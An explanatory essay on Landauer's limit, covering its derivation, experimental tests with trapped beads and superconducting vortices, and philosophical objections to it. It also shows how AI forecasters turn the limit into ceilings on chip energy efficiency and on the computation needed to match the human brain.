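# The Landauer limit as a physical ceiling in forecasts of computing efficiency

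## Why erasing a bit costs energy, and how this was measured

Erasing one bit of information releases, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. This is Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961. The minimum, kT ln 2, is called the Landauer limit.

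Forecasters of artificial intelligence care about the Landauer limit because the amount of computing a given supply of electricity can support depends on how many operations a chip performs per joule. That number has risen for decades. If erasing a bit always takes some minimum amount of energy, and chips keep erasing bits, the number cannot rise forever, and the Landauer limit seems to offer a way to work out its maximum.

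Such forecasts usually measure work in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Efficiency is then measured in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), which is the same as FLOP per second per watt. A chip carries out each FLOP as many much simpler operations on bits, which are physical objects that can be in either of two distinguishable states, 0 or 1. Most of these simple operations are logically irreversible, meaning that the inputs cannot be worked out from the outputs. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four input pairs are equally likely and the gate keeps only its output, about 1.2 bits of information are lost. The simplest irreversible operation is bit erasure, which resets a bit to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it held before, so the old value cannot be recovered.

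The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) recounts that Landauer's paper took up a question John von Neumann had raised about the physical limits of computing. Landauer concluded that logically irreversible operations must give off heat, whatever the hardware. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything might avoid it.

### Deriving the limit

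The standard model of a bit is a single particle that can rest in either of two dips, or wells, separated by a barrier. The left well represents 0 and the right well represents 1. The barrier has to be tall compared with kT, the typical energy of thermal jostling, or the bit will flip by itself.

If the particle is equally likely to be in either well, its entropy, the sum of −k p ln p over states with probabilities p, is k ln 2. Suppose a procedure that works the same way wherever the particle began then resets the bit to 0. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy is zero and the memory has lost k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must have gained at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

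At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, though real chips use far more energy per erasure.

Like the second law, the limit is statistical. Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, simulated erasure in this kind of two-well memory and found that the average heat always exceeded the limit, although single runs often fell below it. Of the runs that began in the wrong well, 7.4 percent ended in the right one and released less heat than kT ln 2, because random thermal motion did part of the work. The chance of undercutting the limit by more than some energy q is at most e^(−q/kT), which for a shortfall of 10 kT is less than one in 20,000. In 1925 Leo Szilard compared the situation to a well-run casino, where a gambler can win now and then but no system assures a profit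 (quoted in Myrvold 2020, *Shakin' All Over*). A chip erases billions of bits a second, so these fluctuations average out and don't bring its average heat per bit below the limit.

### The bead in the laser trap

For half a century nobody tested any of this. The heat is too small for an ordinary calorimeter to measure, so experimenters eventually measured it indirectly, through the motion of a particle. If they know the force on the particle at every moment and can film where it goes, they can calculate the heat by adding up force times displacement along its path.

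A group in Lyon published the first such test in *Nature* in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto gave the full account in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). Their bit was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam can hold such a bead at its focus. The group switched the beam between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, which in effect created two wells at once. The laser's power set the height of the barrier between them. At 48 milliwatts the barrier was above 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds on average to cross it unaided. At 15 milliwatts the barrier was 2.2 kT and the average time was about 10 seconds.

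An erasure began with the bead at rest in one well behind the high barrier. The laser dimmed over one second, lowering the barrier. The water cell then slid sideways at increasing speed, so the water's drag tilted the two wells and pushed the bead toward the one marked 0. After 5 to 40 seconds, the cell stopped and the barrier rose again over one second. Half the runs started in each well, and the procedure was identical for both. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second to within 5 nanometres.

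The heat they report is only the part due to the drag. The steps that lower and raise the barrier should contribute nothing on average if they are slow enough, and in simulations the omitted contributions came to about 10 percent of the limit. The group repeated the cycle a few hundred times for each setting. Longer pushes released less heat per erasure. A fit to the data gives 0.72 kT for an infinitely long push, against a predicted 0.693 kT, plus extra heat inversely proportional to the duration. At five seconds the fitted heat is about 2.3 kT, more than three times the limit.

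The erasure sometimes failed because the bead could slip back while the barrier was still rising, and the success rate never got above about 95 percent. The theoretical minimum heat drops steeply as erasure becomes less reliable, to about 0.5 kT at 95 percent success and 0.19 kT at 80 percent. Bérut and colleagues therefore approximated a perfect erasure by averaging the heat only over runs that ended in the correct well. In their slowest series, with a 40-second push and a force too weak to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, that average was 0.59 kT, below the full limit of kT ln 2. The average over all runs was 0.26 kT, still above the minimum for a procedure that fails one time in five. The results were consistent with the principle, but the agreement with kT ln 2 depended on the approximation.

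Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed the need for it. Their particle was a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located the bead, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert on it at that spot, and electrodes applied that force. Because the wells existed only in software, the experimenters could give them any shape. They chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough that the average time between spontaneous hops was about a hundred times the length of the longest cycle, and every erasure succeeded.

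Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work per erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. Their control may be more informative. They ran the same cycle without the tilt, lowering and raising the barrier but letting the bead settle in either well, so there were two possible states both before and after. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, close to the predicted zero. Moving the barrier up and down slowly enough requires no net work, and work is needed only when two possible states are reduced to one. Single cycles again took less work than the limit, and in some the work was negative.

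Both groups measured the energy that passed through the bead and left out the energy used by the apparatus. Jun and colleagues say their method removes the contributions of the computer, camera and illumination, which are irrelevant to the physical question. That equipment does add to an electricity bill. The laser that lit their bead emitted 5 milliwatts of light, which over 15 seconds is more than 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit.

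### What speed costs

Both experiments approached the limit at finite speeds but reached it only by extrapolation. In the 2014 test, the excess over the limit was about 1.4 kT multiplied by τ₀/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle and τ₀, about 15 seconds, is the time the bead needs to diffuse from one well to the other. Getting within 10 percent of the limit would have taken about five minutes per bit.

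Theory predicts the same pattern. Earlier studies put the work needed to erase a bit at the Landauer limit plus a term inversely proportional to the duration. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020) built on them in *Finite-time Landauer principle* to calculate the least work that can erase a bit in a given time. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) finds the same inverse relation in bounds for many kinds of classical and quantum systems. The companion paper to the 2020 result, *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), describes the infinitely slow case as "never valid for practical systems". *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) finds that practical computing needs fast erasure, which takes far more energy than the limit.

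How far the energy needed to erase a bit exceeds kT ln 2 depends on the device, and the bead is a poor guide to other devices. An erasure is slow if it takes long compared with the time the particle needs to cross between its wells, and that time grows with the square of the distance. If the wells were a thousand times closer together and the particle diffused as freely as before, the 15 seconds would shrink to 15 microseconds. An erasure that takes microseconds can therefore still be slow in this sense if the bit is small enough. Forecasters can safely use kT ln 2 as a floor, but it isn't enough to determine how much energy a bit needs at a billion operations per second.

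Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing, argued in a LessWrong comment that conventional circuits erase a bit by discarding all of its signal energy, which has to be large enough to stand out from thermal noise. Cleverer protocols can get closer to kT ln 2, he wrote, but they generally take longer, and most analyses of them ignore the sometimes substantial energy needed to run the control mechanism. He wants to see a concrete mechanism analysed in detail before anyone draws engineering conclusions. This seems fair, given what the bead experiments left out of their accounting.

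### Norton's objection

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but a persistent minority does not. Its best-known member is John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, who has argued since the late 1990s that the usual proofs assume what they are meant to prove.

The first version of the complaint concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work, violating the second law. The standard defence of the law is that the demon must remember what it has seen, and that erasing this memory takes at least as much work as the demon gained. But the derivation of that minimum, like the one above, starts from the second law. John Earman and Norton argued that Landauer's principle is therefore either unnecessary or insufficient as a defence of the law. In *Notes on Landauer's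 principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, called this the objection with the greatest merit. *An entropic analysis of approximate quantum error correction* (2013) summarises his reply as saying that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law but still has considerable explanatory power. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because the limit follows if they assume that the second law will hold for future chips.

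Norton's other two arguments concern the number itself, and one of them is about noise. A widely discussed proof, published by Ladyman, Presnell, Short and Groisman in 2007, assumed that certain processes on the scale of a single molecule can run with practically no dissipation. Norton denies this. He says a process at that scale moves forward only because the final state is more probable than the initial one, and that the ratio of the two probabilities is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy created. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives a ratio of only 2 to 1. A ratio of even 20 to 1 requires about 3k, more than four times as much. On this view, nothing can reach or even come near the Landauer limit.

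Myrvold, also a philosopher of physics, answered with a proof that accounts for all fluctuations and does not assume the second law. He derives a statistical version of the law from mechanics, assuming that the heat baths start out in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. He then shows that if one procedure takes several distinguishable states to the same final state, with dissipations δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the sum of e^(−δ/k) over those states cannot exceed 1. For two states, the unweighted average of the dissipations must therefore be at least k ln 2. A designer can reduce the dissipation for one state, but this raises the minimum for the other. If erasing a 0 dissipates only 0.1k, erasing a 1 must dissipate at least 2.35k. Myrvold concedes that the theorem would be irrelevant if Norton were right about noise, since every process would then dissipate far more than the limit.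 He replies that noise makes the heat vary from run to run without shifting the average, and that slow enough changes bring the average arbitrarily close to the ideal.

Myrvold and Norton seem to disagree partly over what to count. Myrvold treats the fields and barriers that steer the particle as outside controls and leaves the machinery behind them out of the analysis, while Norton considers a closed system that has to drive itself to completion. The bead experiments support Myrvold if the energy of the outside controls is left out, as it is in his analysis. They approached 0.7 kT despite plenty of noise, using outside controls whose energy nobody counted.

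The remaining argument is about the first step of the derivation, which gave the memory an entropy of k ln 2 because it might hold either value, although a stored bit actually holds one or the other. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) objects that equal odds would describe a memory left alone until thermal noise had scrambled it, and lists several engineers and physicists besides Norton who reject the principle. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) similarly but more carefully argues that the proofs treat our ignorance of the bit's value as a thermodynamic property of the bit.

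Norton nevertheless arrives at the same minimum. In what he calls strong erasure, a single procedure works on both values and leaves no trace of the old one in the environment. The microscopic arrangements that could have come from a 0 and those that could have come from a 1 must then all fit within one final state. That state must be at least twice as large, and doubling its size creates at least k ln 2 of entropy. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant of the bit's value. The Lyon experiment fits this account well, because the bead's starting well was known every time but the procedure didn't use that knowledge. When 0s and 1s aren't equally likely, Norton's minimum is higher than the standard one. For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, the standard minimum is only 0.33 kT, while his is the full 0.69 kT, plus the energy needed to suppress noise. He finds no minimum for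 a weaker kind of erasure that leaves a trace in the environment, but in that case the old value still exists elsewhere. If he is right, a forecast that assumes erasing a bit takes only kT ln 2 is too optimistic.

### Why a colder chip does not lower the bill

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it. At 4.2 K (−269 °C), the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, about 71 times lower than at 300 K.

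A refrigerator must move the heat from the cold memory into the room, and the second law sets a minimum on the work this takes. Even a perfect refrigerator working between 4.2 K and 300 K needs about 70 joules of work for every joule it removes. The room receives both the work and the removed heat, about 71 times the heat that the erasure released, which brings the total back to exactly kT ln 2 at 300 K. Myrvold's version of the second law, which covers exchanges with several heat baths at different temperatures, gives the same answer in one step. If the memory and its refrigerator are treated as a single machine, the machine loses k ln 2 of entropy, which can only go into the room, at room temperature. Only colder surroundings would lower this minimum, and real refrigerators need more work than perfect ones.

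In October 2026, Fridman, Keren and colleagues reported an experiment on a superconducting memory bit in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. They used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current that carries one quantum of magnetic flux, in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 K. Imperfections in the film pin the vortex in place, and in some places two pinning sites are close enough together to act as a double well. The team pushed the vortex back and forth between two such sites with an alternating current and tracked movements of less than a nanometre with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a scanning probe. They calculated the work from the part of the motion that lagged behind the push.

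In the best case, the measured work for a full cycle was four times the Landauer limit, but a full cycle contains two hops and always starts from a known state, so this is not the work needed for an erasure. The widely reported figure of five times the limit comes from a simulation fitted to the measurements, in which the vortex started at random in either well and the force pushed it one way only, at 150,000 cycles per second. Fridman and colleagues expect roughly ten times the limit at speeds up to 250 million cycles per second. At low speeds they measured work below the limit, but only in wells so shallow that the vortex hopped across by itself during the cycle, so the bit lost its value before it could be erased and would be no use as memory.

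Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2.0 × 10⁻²² joules, well under the limit for a bit at room temperature. Including the work done by a perfect refrigerator raises the total energy to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, five times the room-temperature limit. Refrigeration therefore cancels the entire 71-fold saving from running the device cold. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, a report for the technology site TechRadar, notes that the refrigerator considerably shrinks a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. If that million refers to heat released in the cold, a perfect refrigerator would reduce the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and a real one would reduce it further.

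## How forecasters turn the limit into a ceiling on operations per joule

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. To convert it into a ceiling on operations per joule, forecasters must estimate how many bits each operation erases and how far a working device's energy use per erasure must exceed the limit. Both numbers depend on the machine's design. Two published estimates by AI forecasters differ by a factor of about 26,000, mainly because they use different values for them.

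That factor is for 8-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers take less energy, so comparing two efficiencies only makes sense at equal precision, meaning the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Chipmakers write FP4, FP8 and FP16 for floating-point numbers of 4, 8 and 16 bits.

### Ten erasures per operation

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, gives the simpler estimate. The note is about how far AI could improve once AI systems design better software and chips. An 8-bit FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. A joule allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures, so at 10 per FLOP the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a three-million-fold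 improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Ten bits is probably too low for existing kinds of chip, because ordinary gates lose bits at every step of a multiplication, not only at the end. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes as its reference design a standard circuit for multiplying two 4-bit integers. The circuit contains 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). For random inputs, an AND gate and a full adder each lose about 1.2 bits and a half adder loses half a bit, so the circuit loses about 30 bits in total. Forethought's method, which subtracts the output from the input, would give 4.

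An 8-bit integer multiplier of the same design has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, and loses about 140 bits. Floating-point numbers use some of their bits for an exponent, which makes the multiplier smaller but requires other circuits. An 8-bit FLOP therefore probably loses between 30 and 140 bits, which would lower Forethought's ceiling by a factor of 3 to 14.

Ten could be too high for a different kind of machine. Forethought counts one input's worth of bits as lost, but a neural network's weights usually stay in memory for the next calculation. A neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds each product to a running total. If the weight and the input are still in memory, subtracting their product from the new total recovers the old one, so the step loses only what rounding removes. An ordinary chip gains nothing from this because its gates clear their wires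 without using the copy in memory. A chip that did use the copy would be doing reversible computing, which both Forethought and Ho and colleagues exclude from their ceilings.

In *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, Tkachenko (2025) first applies the limit in a way he calls naive and gets roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a 32-bit FLOP. That is about 35 erasures, close to one per bit of the result. He then argues that the multiplications and additions need no erasure if a suitable physical medium carries them out, such as light passing through an optical device, and that only the activation function, which switches each neuron on or off, has to erase anything. His minimum energy for running a network of N neurons once is 2kT ln 2 × f × N, where f is the fraction of neurons that go from on to off between runs.

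If each neuron is on half the time at random, f is a quarter and the minimum is half an erasure per neuron. A neuron with 10,000 inputs needs about 20,000 FLOPs, so the minimum is one erasure per 40,000 FLOPs. The formula ignores the size of the negative values that the activation function sets to zero, but including it would add only a few bits per neuron and barely change the result. The number of erasures per FLOP therefore ranges from about 140 to almost none, depending on the hardware. Forethought's figure of 10 erasures per FLOP would fit a machine that erases each result once and wastes nothing else, but nobody has designed such a machine.

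### Why a switch needs tens of kT

Forethought also assumes that each erasure uses only kT ln 2 of energy. Thermal noise rules this out for a conventional switch. If a transistor holds a bit with energy E, the probability that noise corrupts it is roughly e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit carries no information.

NVIDIA's H100, the graphics processor (GPU) that Ho and colleagues use as their benchmark, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch on each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Limiting thermal errors to one a second would take about 44 kT per switch, and limiting them to one a year would take about 61 kT. Almost any reasonable standard of reliability requires tens of kT per switch, because making errors ten times rarer adds only 2.3 kT.

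Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, make a similar argument from the workings of the transistor. CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all chips today. A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier, but some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross it. To let through r times as much current when the transistor is on, the barrier has to drop by at least kT ln r per electron, or about 14 kT for a ratio of a million. Frank and Edwards put the energy at about 30 kT per channel (the current's path through a transistor) in devices expected for 2028. Conventional circuits discard this energy as heat.

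### Counting switches and wires

Ho and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built reliability into their ceiling and restricted it to CMOS. They aimed for an answer accurate to an order of magnitude. In their model, the energy of one 4-bit FLOP is

E = Q × N_T + C × L × N × V²

where Q is the energy per transistor switch and N_T the number of switches. The rest is the energy for charging the interconnect, the wires that carry signals around the chip: C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage.

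For Q they use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 7 to about 240 kT, which is slightly wider than the estimates in earlier papers. The low end looks too optimistic, since about one switch in 1,400 would go wrong at 7 kT. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 42 kT, close to what an H100 would need to limit thermal errors to one per second.

Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches per FLOP from the 4-bit multiplier. It needs 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because a designer could probably save some. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, so their minimum is 30 switches per FLOP. Their maximum is 3,000, which assumes that control circuits and other overhead multiply the transistor count by ten and that every transistor switches. They base the overhead on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each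 FP16 operation it completes per clock tick. If only a third of those transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Wires use energy because they store charge. Charging and then discharging a wire turns its capacitance times the square of the voltage into heat, half during each step. The capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold improvement. They put the average wire length at 12.5 to 190 nanometres, five times the spacing they expect between transistors, and assume one wire per switch.

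Voltage matters most because the energy depends on its square. Lowering it from 0.6 volts to 0.1, the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range, cuts the energy 36-fold. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved.

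The most favourable combination of these values could not carry a bit reliably. At 0.1 volts, the shortest wire with the lowest capacitance would use 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below the Landauer limit, and its thermal noise would be about 0.13 volts, which is larger than the signal.

Nobody knows where in these ranges the real limits lie, so Ho and colleagues drew values at random many times and calculated E for each draw. They sampled log-uniformly, which makes a value between 30 and 300 as likely as one between 300 and 3,000, and allowed for unknown correlations between the parameters. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

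The energy of a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divide their 4-bit figure by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹². In their summary of the work, they give a 50 percent chance that efficiency stops improving before it reaches a roughly 200-fold gain.

The model includes only the wires in the arithmetic unit, so the ceiling leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules today. Fetching a 4-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 94,000 FLOPs would at the ceiling. Real chips would stay far below the ceiling unless memory took far less energy to read or each fetched number were used in a great many operations.

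For wires alone, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Their range is what the formula gives with V in place of V². This error probably never reached the simulation, so it doesn't show that the headline figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J is wrong. Elsewhere the paper puts the best case for wires at about 10¹⁹, which matches V². A simulation using V also could not have produced the headline figure, because the midpoints of all the ranges would combine to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ and random variation around them can only lower the geometric mean. With V² the corresponding maximum is about 9 × 10¹⁵. Only the simulation code could confirm that the simulation used V².

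At 8 bits their ceiling becomes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, compared with Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹. Using the middle of each range, the energy per switch accounts for a factor of about 60 in the gap. The number of switches accounts for another factor of about 120, since their estimate has 1,200 switches and Forethought's has 10 erasures. Wires and the spread of the simulation account for the remaining factor of about 4.

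### Ten times or two hundred

Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic about conventional chips, putting the low-level energy efficiency of CMOS only about a factor of ten below its ultimate limit. The industry's forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, projects about a twofold improvement by 2037, and they think perhaps another fourfold improvement is possible after that before thermal noise becomes a problem.

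Frank and Edwards differ from Epoch's estimate of 200 partly because they measure the energy of a switching event, while Epoch also counts gains from performing a FLOP with fewer switches. Between the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022, efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, which Frank and Edwards break down into a 200-fold gain from better devices multiplied by a 208-fold gain from better architecture. If devices can improve by another factor of ten, and designers could also remove the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100, the total gain would be about 100-fold, well within the uncertainty of Epoch's estimate.

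The two forecasts also differ on the energy used by the devices. Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to level off at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules by about 2030, and a further fourfold improvement would bring it to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a transistor and its wire together take about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at the midpoints, 140 times less than even that improved figure. A logic signal drives several transistors, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Frank and Edwards attribute a 30- to 40-fold overhead at each logic node to wiring, stray capacitance and the need to drive several gates at once.

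Frank wants the industry to adopt reversible hardware, so he has a reason to stress how little room conventional chips have left to improve. But he bases his estimates on real devices and the industry's roadmap, while Ho and colleagues base theirs on what physics might permit. Their estimate of a 200-fold gain seems more useful as an optimistic bound on conventional CMOS than as a prediction of how efficient it will become.

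### What the ceilings would buy

The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of primary energy in 2021. Ho and colleagues calculate that this much energy would allow around 10³⁵ FLOPs at their FP16 ceiling, some ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Forethought's ceiling would allow 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ 8-bit operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in only 14 years. No single training run could get all the world's energy, so training would reach the limit set by the lower ceiling even sooner.

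The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy at most about 10²² FP16 operations. Hardware currently costs far more than power, so the energy ceiling will matter for prices only once chips are much cheaper. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity.

How soon chips might reach either ceiling depends on how fast their efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 44.

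Those calculations start from older chips. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Rubin GPU lists 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at FP4, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at FP8 and 4 × 10¹⁵ at FP16. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ at FP4, but Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that the chip reaches this rate only by skipping zeros. They describe two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, of which the lower is more efficient. At 1,800 watts, the room left below the ceiling is as follows:

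| Precision | Rubin, FLOP/J | Ceiling, FLOP/J | Room left | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ (Ho and colleagues) | 240-fold | 16 |
| FP8 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ (Ho and colleagues) | 120-fold | 14 |
| FP16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ (Ho and colleagues) | 130-fold | 15 |
| FP8 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ (Forethought) | 3 million-fold | 44 |

If Rubin needs 2,300 watts to reach its listed speeds, the room for improvement at FP4 grows to about 310-fold. AMD's rival MI455X, launched in July 2026, may be slightly more efficient. AMD lists 40.3 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second for the chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* mentions a projected power of around 1.7 kilowatts. These figures would give 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, leaving room for about a 200-fold improvement at FP4 and 100-fold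 at FP8 and FP16. All these estimates use the peak performance of the chip alone. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site built around Rubin work out at 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, about 28 percent less than for the GPU alone.

The room left below the ceiling differs between precisions because real chips don't follow the squared rule. Rubin is about nine times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, and the MI455X is eight times as fast, but under the rule both would be 16 times as fast.

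Progress has also depended heavily on reducing numerical precision. Rubin performs only 1.6 times as many FP16 operations per second as its predecessor, Blackwell, but draws at least 1,800 watts compared with Blackwell's 1,000 to 1,400, so its FP16 efficiency has hardly changed. Its FP4 rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's. According to the National Academies, William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, credits the past decade's large efficiency gains in AI chips to shorter numbers, down from 32 bits to 4, and not to smaller transistors. Few bits are left to remove, so assuming a 40 percent annual improvement at fixed precision may be too optimistic. Ho and colleagues cite a slower trend for GPUs at a fixed 32 bits, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

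## Using the limit to judge brains and evolution

Forecasters also apply the Landauer limit to living things. A brain runs on a known amount of power, so the limit caps how many bits it can erase each second. With one more assumption, forecasters can also use this cap to work out how much computing power would be enough for a machine to do everything a brain can do. Some have extended the argument from a single brain to all of evolution.

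### The brain's twenty watts

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. One of his four approaches, the limit method, starts from Landauer's principle.

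The human brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 K, the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Cold weather makes no difference, because the brain has to release its heat into the blood and skull.

The method converts erasures into FLOP/s by assuming that a computer needs at most one FLOP to reproduce what the brain does with each bit it erases. If so, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Landauer's principle doesn't guarantee this assumption, since a brain that computed reversibly could do a great deal of work between erasures. Carlsmith therefore asked several experts about the argument, with the cap rounded to 10²².

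Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the assumption very likely to hold. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he said that computers generally erase about one bit per operation, and that doing many operations per erasure would mean creating almost no entropy. He doubted that the brain could manage this, because it is large and warm, its signals have to be stronger than the noise, and its chemicals spread by diffusion. He expected the brain's actual computation to be many orders of magnitude below the cap, which he compared to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

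The physicist Jess Riedel agreed, for a different reason. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off the rock, and the brain has to throw away a lot of information to reduce what the eyes receive to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, rejected the argument but accepted its conclusion. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he thought good enough hardware could do extremely complex computations with almost no erasures. If proteins could multiply large matrices directly, Landauer's principle would only require the multiplications to be invertible, and invertible ones are just as useful for deep learning. He accepted the conclusion because of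 the brain's energy supply. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimated that the brain uses at most 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten of them per FLOP, so he was very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves a tenfold margin, is enough.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepted the cap on erasures as a first rough bound but said that a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's principle concerns the fall in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain keeps taking in new information and its entropy changes little over time. Wolpert had found that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, but he expected neurons to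 be much less efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank could not rule out that slow, nearly reversible chemical processes contribute to thought, but he would assume that their effect is small.

The assumption of one FLOP per erasure therefore rests on expert judgement about biology. Carlsmith warns that his experts may not be representative, and he doesn't consider the method airtight.

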